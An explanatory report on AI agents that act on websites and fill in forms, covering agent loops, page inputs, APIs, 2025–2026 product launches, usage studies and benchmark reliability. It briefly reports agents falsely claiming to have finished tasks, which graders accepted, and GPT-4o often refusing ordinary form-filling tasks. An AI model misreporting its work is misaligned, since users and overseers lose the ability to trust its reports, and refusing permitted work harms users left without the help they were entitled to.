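# AI agents that act on websites and fill in forms: their deployment in 2025 and the governance questions they raise

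## What a web-acting agent is and how it fills in a form

A web-acting agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites by choosing and executing actions such as clicking, typing and submitting. A person states a goal in ordinary language, such as booking a table or renewing a parking permit, and software built around a large language model goes through the necessary web pages for them. AI companies began offering such agents to the public in 2025.

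*Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) traces the research back to WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that used a browser to answer questions, and to ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. Early agents had trouble clicking the right button. According to Aggarwal and Welleck's *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026), agents two years earlier relied on labels drawn over the screen, or on a second model, to locate their targets. General computer-use models, which operate ordinary software through its screen, came next. Anthropic released its first in October 2024, and OpenAI followed in January 2025.

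For example, a tenant whose washing machine has flooded the kitchen might want to claim on a household policy. The insurer's online form has boxes for name, address, policy number and the date of the damage, a drop-down list of causes, a button for uploading a photograph, a declaration that everything stated is true, and a submit button. The tenant gives an agent the policy document and a photograph and tells it to file the claim.

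The tenant is the user, the person who instructs the agent. The insurer is the site operator because it runs the website, and the developer is the company that builds and supplies the agent. Some cases also involve a deployer, a business that uses the agent in its own operations or offers it to its customers. If the tenant had used an agent included in a broker's app, the broker would be the deployer, but there is no deployer when a tenant subscribes directly to the developer's product.

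No single party controls the whole arrangement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that almost all of them relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a developer has often bought the central component from another company. When a business builds its own agent on a developer's platform, the developer cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. The insurer built its form for people and may have no relationship with the developer.

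### Where the boundary runs

Staufer and colleagues included an agent in their index only if it could work with little oversight, pursue a goal through several steps without instructions for each, change something outside the conversation, and handle tasks that nobody had fully specified. Four familiar kinds of software each lack at least one of these properties, though each kind has a borderline case.

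A chatbot produces text. Asked about the flooded kitchen, it can explain how to claim, and with web search it can find and summarise the insurer's claims page, but it doesn't fill in the form. However, Staufer and colleagues found that a single chat interface could range from answering questions at L1 to acting on websites at L4, on a scale of autonomy from L1, where the user directs each step, to L5, where the user only observes. Users may not anticipate which request will trigger a real action. It therefore makes more sense to classify the task than the product. ChatGPT, for example, is a chatbot while it explains the form and a web-acting agent once it starts to fill it in.

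A web-acting agent operates a web page's controls to get a task done. A search crawler has no such task and only fetches pages in bulk to build an index or a collection of text. A program that fetches one page because a user has just asked about it is harder to classify. Perplexity, an AI search company, argues that such assistants "work just like a human assistant" and so need not follow robots.txt, the file in which a site states which automated visitors may fetch which pages. Whether or not that argument is right, a program that only reads the page is not a web-acting agent.

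Browser autofill puts stored details into boxes that it recognises. It could supply the tenant's name and address but would have no basis for picking a cause of damage. A language model that read the policy, proposed a value for every box and then stopped would be a borderline case, because it makes choices but does not act on their results. If the insurer's page rejected the policy number and the program read the error message, corrected the entry and carried on, it would be an agent. Developers may also keep autofill separate from the agent. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, cannot use autofill data or saved passwords.

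Scripted office automation follows steps that a person has set in advance, such as copying a cell into a box or pressing a button. A script is cheap and predictable, but it can break when, for example, an insurer redesigns its claim form. Many business products now place a language model inside such a workflow, and an incoming email can start it without anyone watching. The workflow is still a script if the model only sorts the email into a category, but a stage that gives the model the insurer's website and the goal of filing a claim is a web-acting agent, even if nobody typed an instruction that day.

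### The agent loop

In the agent loop, the model repeatedly receives the state of the page, decides on a step and acts. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which introduced the model behind the company's first web-acting agent, Operator, divides the loop into perception, reasoning and action. In perception, the software adds a new screenshot to the model's input. In reasoning, the model writes out its next steps, based on current and past screenshots and its past actions. In action, it clicks, scrolls or types.

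Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, put the same process into a formula. At step t the model π selects an action

aₜ ∼ π( · | I, oₜ, o₀, a₀, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁ )

where I is the instruction, oₜ is the current view of the page, and the remaining terms are the earlier views and actions. Everything the model has to go on is inside those brackets. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, decides what goes in: it passes on the page, executes the chosen action and applies limits. Aggarwal and Welleck's scaffold, for example, discards the ten oldest screenshots whenever twenty have accumulated, while Enomoto and colleagues stopped every task after 15 steps and counted an unfinished one as a failure.

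Each pass through the loop requires inference, which means running the trained model to produce output. This work is usually measured in tokens, which are units of text or image data. A form that takes twenty steps needs about twenty rounds of inference, and the number of tokens in each round can grow as the history lengthens.

For the insurance claim, the first screenshot might show the insurer's home page. The model picks out the link to the claims page and the scaffold clicks it. On the form, the agent clicks the name box, types, and moves to the next. The drop-down list takes at least two steps because the options appear only after a click, and the model has to see "burst pipe", "appliance leak" and "storm" before it can choose. The tenant said "flood", which is not on the list, so for the first time the agent has to do more than copy. The upload needs a file from outside the page. The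 declaration is mechanically the simplest step, a single click, but it states that the rest of the form is true.

OpenAI trained its model to ask for the user's confirmation before it finalises an action with an outside effect, such as submitting an order, and to turn to the user for login details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Otherwise, the loop runs until the model judges the task complete. That judgement can be wrong, for example if the insurer's site rejects the form and shows the reason below the visible part of the page, where an agent working from screenshots will have to scroll down to find it.

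### Three ways to take in a page

The model can receive the same page as a picture, as code or as an outline. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows a Wikipedia home page in all three forms: a screenshot, a block of HTML tags, and a list with entries such as "link 'HomePage', clickable".

Screenshots work almost anywhere. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test suite that spans desktop, mobile and web software, uses them by default because they do not require every application to supply clean structural data. A screenshot also shows the layout as a person sees it, including a pop-up window that covers half the form. However, it leaves out whatever is off-screen, and the model has to point accurately. In October 2025 tests described in *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), the Atlas agent sometimes spent several minutes trying to pick a day from a calendar with cells 24 pixels wide. The tenant's form has the same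 kind of calendar. Models have probably become better at pointing since then. By November 2026, Aggarwal and Welleck had reported that a single general model could operate a computer by writing click coordinates as ordinary text, without labels or a second model to help.

Page code gives the model the page's structure directly. In HTML, the language in which web pages are written, a drop-down list is a "select" element with an "option" element for each choice, and a separate "label" element holds its name. An agent that reads the code can see all the causes of damage without opening the list. But the code can be long. Vardanyan found that one text box, labelled "Total Weight (kg)", took more than 100 lines of HTML. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Agent Are You?* that code may also contain text that a person looking at the page would never see. Kim, Kim and colleagues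 (2026) observe in *WEB$HELL* that stripping a page down to clean text can remove the information needed to use buttons and input boxes. The agent could then read about the claim without being able to make it.

The accessibility tree is the outline that a browser prepares for screen readers and other assistive technology. It lists each element by its role and label and omits decoration. Vardanyan's 100-line text box shrinks to two entries, and the agent can type into it by giving its reference number instead of its position on the screen. But the tree depends on how well the site labels its elements. Vardanyan, who runs a company that sells a browser agent, reports that even well-known form builders leave the buttons for calendars and drop-down lists unlabelled. On such a form, the list of causes might appear in the tree as a button with no name.

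Enomoto and colleagues compared these inputs on 330 tasks in workplace software. The accessibility tree came to about 6,700 tokens per step and the HTML to about 56,700. Stronger models completed more tasks with HTML (73% against 56% for GPT-5.1 at its higher reasoning setting), while weaker models mostly did worse with it. The stronger models' gains came from filtering and sorting lists and from reading charts. On tasks that involved creating a record through a form, HTML lowered the success of nearly every model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the one clear exception. The accessibility tree may well be the better input for the tenant's claim if the insurer has labelled its form properly.

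Many agents combine inputs, though evidence that this helps is mixed. Adding screenshots to the tree improved the stronger models' results by one to seven percentage points in Enomoto and colleagues' tests. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) switched screenshots off because the images had reduced performance in earlier experiments with the same simulated shops.

### Calling the site's programming interface

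An agent can sometimes bypass the web page and use a programming interface, or API, which is a set of functions that a site operator makes available to other software. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) notes that one function call can replace a series of menus, clicks and typed entries. If the insurer offered a function for filing claims, the agent would send the policy number, the cause and the photograph in a single structured message.

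Interfaces differ from site to site, a problem that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) addresses. Anthropic published this open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside systems in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). A server describes its tools, and the agent calls one by name and supplies the values. In the version released in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server can also request more input, such as a missing value or the user's confirmation, before it proceeds. The insurer could use this to require a pause before the declaration, whereas on an ordinary web page the pause depends on how the developer built the agent.

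Steiner and colleagues tested such interfaces by building four simulated shops and running the same 91 tasks through each type of access, using four models from 2025. Agents that worked through the web pages took an average of 291 seconds and about 241,000 tokens per task, compared with 62 seconds and about 140,000 tokens for agents that used MCP. The MCP agents scored 0.92 out of 1 on filling a basket and checking out, the tasks closest to an insurance form, while the page-based agents scored 0.77.

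The difference in accuracy may not last. When Aggarwal and Welleck gave newer models the same operations through a screen and through an API, the results differed by no more than four points in all four comparisons. The tasks involved moving through 3D scenes and marking objects in video, on screens they had designed themselves, so the finding may not hold on a cluttered insurance site. They still expect the two methods to differ in efficiency.

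The main disadvantage of an API is that somebody has to build it, whereas an agent that can use existing web pages needs no work from the site operator. WebMCP, a proposed web standard, would reduce the work of building an interface for agents by letting a site annotate its existing HTML form. Chrome for Developers (2026) gives the example of a "submit_application" tool that makes clear whether a box is for a full name or only a surname. In October 2026 the standard was still in trial, and an agent had to visit a page to find out whether it offered any tools. Meanwhile, products use both APIs and web pages. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use a connected app when that can complete the task directly, and can otherwise work through the website.

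### Where the browser runs

A hosted browser runs on the developer's servers while the user watches remotely. Operator worked this way, and so does ChatGPT's cloud browser. This keeps the agent away from the open tabs, cookies and passwords on the user's own machine. MacStories found in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* that work also continues after the user switches that machine off. But the remote browser does not start out logged in to any sites, so the tenant has to sign in to the insurer's site through it. The tenant also has to send the photograph of the kitchen to the developer's servers before the agent can upload it. OpenAI promised in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that Operator would take no screenshots while the user typed in a password or payment details.

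A local browser runs on the user's own device, where the tenant may already be logged in to a bank and an email account as well as the insurer. Developers therefore restrict what the agent can reach. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent cannot download files or open the computer's file system, and it pauses on sensitive sites, such as bank websites, to make sure the user is watching. An agent with those limits could complete most of the claim form, but the tenant would probably have to select the photograph by hand.

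An agent that runs locally can still rely on a model hosted elsewhere. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's machine, but its assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return, according to a US appeals court ruling that the law firm Wilson Sonsini quotes in *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). In a system like this, the tenant's name, address and policy number leave the device as soon as they appear in a screenshot, before anyone submits the form.

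## Deployment: which products were released in 2025, to whom and for what

By the end of July 2025, at least six companies had released an agent that acts on websites in some form, but not all of these agents were available to the general public. Anthropic's was for programmers and Microsoft's was for businesses. Amazon was testing its agent with some shoppers in its app. Google and Perplexity charged $200 a month or more for theirs, while OpenAI had just begun to offer one to subscribers paying $20 a month.

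### What "deployed" can mean

Companies and journalists use "deployed" and "launched" for releases that differ widely in who can use the agent and whether anyone watches it work.

In a demonstration, the developer shows the agent at work but lets only its own staff or a few chosen testers try it. Google introduced Project Mariner, a browser agent built on its Gemini models, this way in December 2024. In a research preview, outsiders can use the agent, but the developer still describes it as unfinished. OpenAI released Operator as a research preview on 23 January 2025, warned that it might make mistakes, and offered it only with a $200-a-month plan. In May 2025, Google opened Mariner to US subscribers paying $249.99 a month but still called it a research prototype.

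Some agents are sold as a feature of an ordinary consumer subscription, which many people will have bought for other reasons. ChatGPT agent and Comet were both first released this way in July 2025. Others are built through a developer interface, where the company sells access to a model and the customer's programmers have to build the scaffold around it. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* notes that Anthropic released its "computer use" through such an interface in October 2024, when most agents were available only to developers.

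A company can also run an agent unattended, so that a schedule or an incoming message starts each task and no employee watches the screen. Whether an agent runs unattended depends on how the customer uses it, which may not be clear from the terms of sale. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), subscribers can set a completed task to repeat, for example to produce a report every Monday morning. An office worker who did this was running an unattended agent on a consumer plan. A business could also pay for a tool designed for unattended work and still have someone check every step.

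### What was on offer by July 2025

| Product and developer | Date | Kind of release | Price or tier | Where the browser runs | Advertised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use (Anthropic) | October 2024 | Developer interface | Fee per token | On a computer that the customer provides | Operating ordinary software through its screen |
| Project Mariner (Google) | December 2024; open to subscribers from May 2025 | Demonstration, then research preview | $249.99 a month, US only | Google's servers (from May 2025) | Looking up information, booking, buying |
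| Operator (OpenAI) | 23 January 2025 | Research preview | $200 a month, US only | OpenAI's servers | Filling in forms, ordering groceries, booking a campsite |
| Buy for Me (Amazon) | April 2025 | Preview for some shoppers | Free, US only | Amazon's systems | Buying from other brands' websites |
| Computer use in Copilot Studio (Microsoft) | April 2025 | Research preview for businesses | Selected Copilot Studio customers | Microsoft's servers | Data entry, market research, invoice processing |
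| Comet (Perplexity) | 9 July 2025 | Paid consumer feature | $200 a month, plus some people from a waiting list | The user's own device | Scheduling meetings, sending email, booking flights, shopping |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | 17 July 2025 | Paid consumer feature | From $20 a month | OpenAI's servers | Planning and booking travel, buying ingredients, making slides and spreadsheets |

ChatGPT agent replaced Operator, whose separate website OpenAI closed some weeks later. It combined Operator's ability to click and type with deep research, a ChatGPT tool that reads many pages and writes a report. OpenAI explained the merger by saying that many of the requests people had made to Operator were better suited to deep research.

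The new product cost a tenth as much as Operator had, but OpenAI limited its use. Subscribers on the $200 plan could send the agent 400 messages a month and other paying users 40, with more available for extra credits. The lower limit works out to little more than one message a day, which is enough for an occasional errand but hardly for someone who wants to hand over all their online chores. Subscribers in Switzerland and the European Economic Area had to wait for access.

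OpenAI also named launch partners for Operator, including DoorDash, Instacart, OpenTable, Priceline, StubHub, Thumbtack and Uber, whose websites cover most of the errands in OpenAI's advertising. It said it was working with the City of Stockton to make it easier to enrol in city services. These partners had agreed to let agents use their sites, unlike the tenant's insurer. Amazon later went to court to keep Comet out of its shop, although its own Buy for Me places orders on other companies' websites.

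Operator could have trouble even on websites that had agreed to its use. When Platformer's columnist, who lived in San Francisco, asked it to buy groceries on Instacart, it began searching for milk in Des Moines, Iowa, without asking for a location. It took 15 minutes to add bananas, seltzer and raspberries to the basket. The main problem was that Operator's remote browser had none of the columnist's logins or settings.

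### Agents inside companies

In the first company-side products, a business deploys the agent. The computer-use feature in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building business agents, lets an agent operate websites and desktop programs that have no programming interface. The business that sets up the agent is the deployer, and the person whose invoice it processes may never know an agent was involved. Amazon is both developer and deployer of Buy for Me. The shopper taps a button in Amazon's app, and the agent enters the shopper's name, address and payment details on the brand's own website.

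Companies' actual use of such agents is much harder to measure. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studies this through the tools that agents call, using data on 177,436 tools that programmers published with the Model Context Protocol between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something. Tools that change something grew from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, mainly because of general tools for operating a browser or a whole computer. The number of servers with a tool for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

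This is good evidence that programmers wanted agents to act, but weaker evidence about offices. Software and IT tools made up 90% of downloads, while tools for business management, finance and customer service made up only 5%. A programmer may well install a browser tool to test a website they are building rather than to fill in another company's form. Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers, and downloads don't show whether anyone used the tool. Stein accepts that the figures may mostly reflect what developers were trying out.

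Stein summarises a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in operation. Of those deployers, 68% typically allowed their agents no more than ten steps before a person stepped in, so most of these agents did not run fully unattended. Under that limit, a claim form that takes twenty steps would stop for an employee at least once.

Some people use AI agents for work outside company accounts. In a US poll for Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), 36% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, but only about 18% said that their employer provided a chatbot. The poll covered AI tools in general, but agents seem to follow the same pattern. Perplexity's figures for Comet exclude all business accounts, yet 30% of the requests to its agent were for professional purposes. In such cases, the employer has not chosen the agent and may not know that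 it is acting on the company's behalf.

### Who used Comet, and for what

The Comet figures come from *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of how people used a web-acting agent in 2025. It draws on hundreds of millions of queries by millions of desktop users between 9 July and 22 October. The researchers counted a query as "agentic" only if the assistant took control of the browser or acted on another application, such as an email program, so a plain web search did not count. They then took a random sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent at least once and used a classifier to sort all their agentic queries by purpose. On 1,000 labelled queries, the classifier chose the right broad topic 89% of the time and the right task 81% of the time.

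Productivity, which includes email, documents and account settings, accounted for 36% of agentic queries. Learning and research made up 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. The most common task, at 9%, was help with course exercises. Creating or editing documents and forms came third, at just under 7%. Seven of the ten most common tasks consisted of searching for something, summarising it or navigating a course website, and none of the ten was a purchase or booking.

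So the agent often clicked and typed in order to read. This fits with what OpenAI had noticed about Operator, but differs from the grocery orders and dinner reservations in the advertising. Yang and colleagues also found that use shifted over time from travel and media to productivity, learning and job-related tasks. People seem to have tried the advertised errands first and then kept the agent for coursework and office work.

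A few large websites received much of this traffic. Google's document tools accounted for 12% of queries, email services for 11%, LinkedIn for 9% and YouTube for 7%. Account management queries were spread much more widely, with the five busiest sites receiving only 28% of them. An insurer's claims page is probably among the many sites that agents rarely visit.

The agent's users were unrepresentative of the public. The researchers inferred occupations from the queries of another random sample of 100,000 Comet users. Digital technology workers made up 28% of those who had used the agent, and students 12%. Across countries, the number of agent users per head rose steeply with income. Those who got Comet in July, when it cost $200 a month, were 4% of all its users but made 19% of the agentic queries.

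Yang and colleagues calculate that the average user in the July group made nine times as many agentic queries as the average user in the October group, which joined when Comet became free worldwide. They relate this to the usual enthusiasm of early adopters, but part of the gap arises because the July group had 15 weeks in which to make queries and the October group had less than three. Users making queries at the same rate would therefore have differed about fivefold.

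There are other reasons for caution. Five of the six authors work at Perplexity. The results are mostly shares and ratios, so they don't show what proportion of Comet users ever tried the agent or how many came back each week. A query counts even if the agent failed to do what the user wanted.

### Thirty-one first-time users

Usage logs do not record why someone gives up. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people, most of them frequent chatbot users, try an agent for the first time. In a one-hour video call, each person thought aloud while attempting two of three 20-minute tasks with Operator or Manus, another general-purpose agent that controls a browser. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

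Participants generally completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they were simple and known to be feasible. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, Operator averaged 89 for the holiday task and 70 for the slides task, while Manus averaged 78 and 91. Participants clearly liked the agents, but the exact differences between these scores mean little because only 9 to 13 people rated each combination of agent and task.

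Even so, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as being blocked by a website's defences against bots. Operator usually froze without an error message when this happened. Some participants did not notice the error, and others blamed their own computer or their own ignorance. When Operator asked one participant to take over and sign in to Google Slides, the participant thought this meant making the slides by hand and complained that it was "throwing the job back at me".

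Shome and colleagues identify five barriers to use. People did not know what the agents could do or how much to tell them. The agents required people to trust them, including with account passwords, before giving them reason to. They did not adapt to how closely each person wanted to be involved, they produced logs that were hard to follow, and they were poor at recognising when they were stuck. The first barrier probably matters most for adoption, because it affects people before the agent has done anything.

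The study has no comparison group doing the same tasks by hand, so it cannot show whether the agents saved anyone time. The participants were also volunteers in a research session, with an interviewer to keep them going. At home, someone whose screen froze would be more likely to give up.

### Was 2025 the year of adoption?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". By the end of the year, people commonly called 2025 the year of the agent, which was accurate in terms of availability. In January, Americans had to pay $200 a month to use Operator. By 2 October, Comet was free worldwide. OpenAI released Atlas for Mac on 21 October, but only paying subscribers could use its agent.

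ChatGPT agent reached four million paying weekly users around the time of its launch, according to The Information, a technology news outlet. That was about 11% of ChatGPT's 35 million paying weekly users and 0.6% of its 680 million weekly users overall.

Within a few months, most of these users had left, fewer than one million remained, and OpenAI had halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents to $1.4 billion. These figures come from one unnamed person with knowledge of the project, and the user count may leave out people who moved to the agent in Atlas. OpenAI had also aimed for 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. Only about 5% of weekly users paid for ChatGPT, so the company could not have met that target without opening the agent to people who didn't pay.

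The Information's source said the decline happened because people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent. Shome and colleagues saw much the same thing in their participants. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* also lists problems with speed, reliability and security. Tight message limits probably contributed too.

Epoch AI concluded from a poll in late 2025 that most consumers used AI as a search and writing assistant, not as an agent. Among recent AI users, 58% had looked up information with it, 32% had used it for help with writing and 30% for advice. The published categories don't include tasks on websites, so the poll is only indirect evidence about the use of agents. Web-acting agents became available in 2025 and, on these numbers, several million people tried them but far fewer used them regularly. Nobody has published a reliable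 count of agents running unattended in companies.

Agents that write software did better. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes software as a field where AI's output is valuable and comparatively easy to check. A user can run a program to see if it works, but the tenant may not learn for weeks that the agent picked the wrong cause of damage. In July 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported OpenAI's estimate that Codex and ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks, had about 10 million weekly users between them. Codex alone had roughly eight million.

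### The personal agents of 2026

The next wave of consumer products came in the second half of 2026. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in August. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to the Associated Press report *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). Muse is free, and Meta plans to earn money by taking a cut of transactions. Ten million is more than ChatGPT agent ever had, but an account shows only that someone signed up, and ChatGPT agent's user numbers peaked around its launch.

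OpenAI followed in September with Dots, agents inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. At first they were available only on the Pro plan, which by then cost $100 a month. Altman told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that the feature needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI learn how people used it. On 2 December the company extended Dots to the $20 plan and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

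These products don't always wait to be asked, which helps users who don't know what to ask. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, which removes one of the main annoyances of Operator. OpenAI turns dots on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, so an employer can become a deployer of web-acting agents without separately deciding to introduce them.

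Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, tried a Dot at the launch. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a news summary of his column, the agent helped him fill in a document for an insurance broker by finding his lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents. This was one reporter's limited test, but the task was much closer to the tenant's claim than buying groceries is.

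## Capability: which web tasks agents complete and how reliably

Casey Newton's agent, Dot, completed one form when it helped him with a document for his insurance broker. That single success doesn't show how often Dot would complete other people's forms, or whether it would complete his again.

Most published scores give the share of a set of tasks that an agent completes, usually with one attempt at each. They don't measure how reliably it repeats a task. An agent with an average of 60% might complete any given form six times out of ten, or it might always complete the same 60 forms out of 100 and never the other 40. A broker who files claims every day can learn which forms the agent always fails on and keep those away from it, but if the failures are unpredictable, somebody has to check every form. Even an agent with a 90% chance of success on each claim has only a 35% chance of getting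 ten right in a row.

### How errors compound within a form

The same arithmetic applies inside a single form. If an agent gets each field right with probability p, and errors in different fields are independent, the chance that all n fields are right is

P(whole form right) = pⁿ

An agent that is 98% accurate on each field would complete a 30-field form without errors about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). To reach 95%, it would need to be about 99.8% accurate on each field.

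In practice errors are rarely independent, and an agent that gets 98% of fields right could complete anywhere between 40% and 98% of 30-field forms without a mistake. It makes an average of 0.6 errors per form, so if no two errors fall on the same form, 60% of forms contain a mistake. This could happen if the agent handled 29 fields perfectly but got one awkward calendar wrong on six forms out of ten. At the other extreme, all the errors fall on the same 2% of forms. For example, an agent that opens last year's policy document by mistake will get the policy number, the dates and the level of cover wrong together, but may complete every other claim perfectly.

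One wrong answer on a form can also lead to others. If the tenant's agent picks "burst pipe" instead of "appliance leak", the insurer's site may go on to ask about plumbing, and every later answer will be wrong too. A site that rejects an impossible date lets the agent try again, but the insurer's site can't detect this error because "burst pipe" is a valid answer.

### What OpenAI reported in January 2025

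OpenAI published three main scores for the model behind Operator. The lowest was 38.1% on OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a whole computer. The previous best score was 22.0%, and people scored 72.4%. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to download the lecture slides from a course website into an open folder without changing the file names.

WebArena tests agents on working copies of an online shop, a forum and similar sites, which researchers host themselves so that the sites stay the same between tests. The model behind OpenAI's Operator scored 58.1%, compared with 78.2% for people. WebVoyager tests agents on live websites such as Amazon, GitHub and Google Maps, with tasks such as taking a grammar quiz on the Cambridge Dictionary site and reporting the score. The model scored 87% on WebVoyager, but OpenAI gave no human score and noted that most of the tasks were relatively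 simple.

OpenAI also reported results for a few tasks that it ran ten times each, which developers seldom do. Operator succeeded every time at entering a seven-item shopping list in a to-do app and at building a playlist of 1990s songs. It succeeded three times out of ten at finding a townhouse in Seattle that met conditions on price, size and energy efficiency, and four times out of ten at formatting text in an unfamiliar editor.

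On another task, success depended on how the request was worded. Operator succeeded three times out of ten when asked to find a wheelchair-accessible London concert hall with parking for under £90 an hour, and eight out of ten when the request also gave a finishing time and suggested looking in the site's filters. A user who already knows where the filters are has less need of an agent. Ten trials are also too few to measure the effect precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate of anything from about 11% to 60%. OpenAI chose the tasks to illustrate strengths and weaknesses.

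Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for a revised version of OSWorld, provides some indirect evidence on how consistently agents perform when they repeat a task. Agent S3, a system from Simular that used GPT-5, averaged 62.6% over ten runs, and its total varied little from run to run. When it made ten attempts at each task and picked one to submit, it scored 69.9%. Picking can help only if some attempts succeed where others fail, so the results on many individual tasks must have varied between attempts.

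### Why a high score can mislead

Operator's 87% score on WebVoyager probably overstates how reliably it completes web tasks. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a simple program that searched Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It solved 51 of 100 tasks sampled from WebVoyager without clicking a filter or filling in a box on the site it opened. The benchmark covered only 15 websites, and a language model had written many of its tasks. The usual automatic grader, also a language model, often marked tasks as complete when an agent falsely claimed to have finished them.

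Xue and colleagues then assembled Online-Mind2Web, a harder set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They started each agent on the right site and told it not to use Google. At least two people judged every run from its screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. The crude search program solved 22% of a sample of these tasks.

Operator completed 61.3% of tasks, and Anthropic's computer use agent, with Claude 3.7, completed 56.3%. The other four agents completed between 28% and 31%, including SeeAct, which dated from early 2024. After a little over a year of claimed progress, only two agents were clearly better than SeeAct. Task length strongly affected success. Operator completed 83% of the tasks that took a person five steps or fewer, but all six agents did worse on longer ones.

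Of Operator's errors, 58% involved filters and sorting, such as a wrong price range or a missing date limit. Some runs failed because an agent filled in a form but never clicked the submit button. The tenant would find that mistake especially hard to notice, because the form would look finished.

An agent's score also depends on the system around the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22 runs of Online-Mind2Web with two freely available scaffolds and a dozen models. The best combination, SeeAct with GPT-5, scored 42.3%, well below Operator's earlier result, although GPT-5 was newer than Operator's model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% in one scaffold and 36.7% in the other.

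Benchmarks can also understate what agents can do. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They concluded that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong because the grader had rejected correct work or the task was impossible. On WebArena, the grader was wrong in 5 of 23 cases. They found no wrong verdicts among 24 on WorkArena, which checks the records and fields an agent leaves in business software. Form filling may therefore be easier to grade fairly than open-ended browsing, since each field has a known correct value. The audit covered only failures, so it does not measure how often benchmarks count bad work as a success.

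### Filling in forms

Two research groups tested form filling directly in 2025, and both reported very poor results. These results show where the difficulty lay, but they are not a good guide to how a full web-acting agent would do on the tenant's claim.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 25 web forms for *FormFactory*, including a loan application, a job application and a health insurance claim. They wrote 50 cases for each form, 1,250 in total. In each case, the model received a document, such as a CV, and a picture of the form, and had to produce the clicks and text to complete it. They tested six general models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None completed even 2% of forms from start to finish.

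The models mostly produced the right content but usually clicked in the wrong place. In most types of field, fewer than 10% of clicks landed on the right target, and for dates and checkboxes none did. Five of the six models scored between 58% and 73% on content across whole forms, while GPT-4o scored 11% because it often refused the task. These content scores are generous because Li and colleagues gave credit if the right text appeared anywhere in a model's output, even if it never reached the form.

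The design of the test explains much of the failure. A model had to produce every action for a page at once from a single screenshot, without seeing where its clicks landed. An agent loop would have given it a new screenshot after the first miss. The "under 2%" figure therefore measures how accurately general models of early 2025 could place clicks without visual feedback.

*FormGym* (Toles, Song and colleagues, 2025) used printable forms instead of web pages. The forms are flat images, like scanned PDFs, with no clickable boxes. The hardest set consisted of US car loan applications with an average of 89 fields per page. If errors were independent, an agent with 99% accuracy per field would fill in an 89-field page perfectly only about 41% of the time.

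Claude 4 filled an average of 4.5% of fields correctly, and GPT-5 1.2%, when they had to give coordinates for each piece of text. Claude Computer Use, which could see its own work, reached 21.1% by typing onto the form in an online photo editor, with a limit of five minutes per page. On the car loan forms it managed less than 3%. When Toles and colleagues gave Claude 4 the exact position of every field, its accuracy rose to 75.3%. Finding the right place was therefore the largest problem, but about a quarter of the fields were still wrong or empty even when the model had the positions.

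Two of the remaining weaknesses matter for the tenant. On the car loan forms, Claude's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% when some of the applicant's details came as a picture of another form instead of plain text, and a tenant's policy document may well be a scan. The models also stopped too soon. They had up to five rounds to correct their work, but Claude ended every session after the first, and in some tests the models did not even attempt half of the fields. Toles and colleagues recommend that a qualified person proofread every form an agent fills in.

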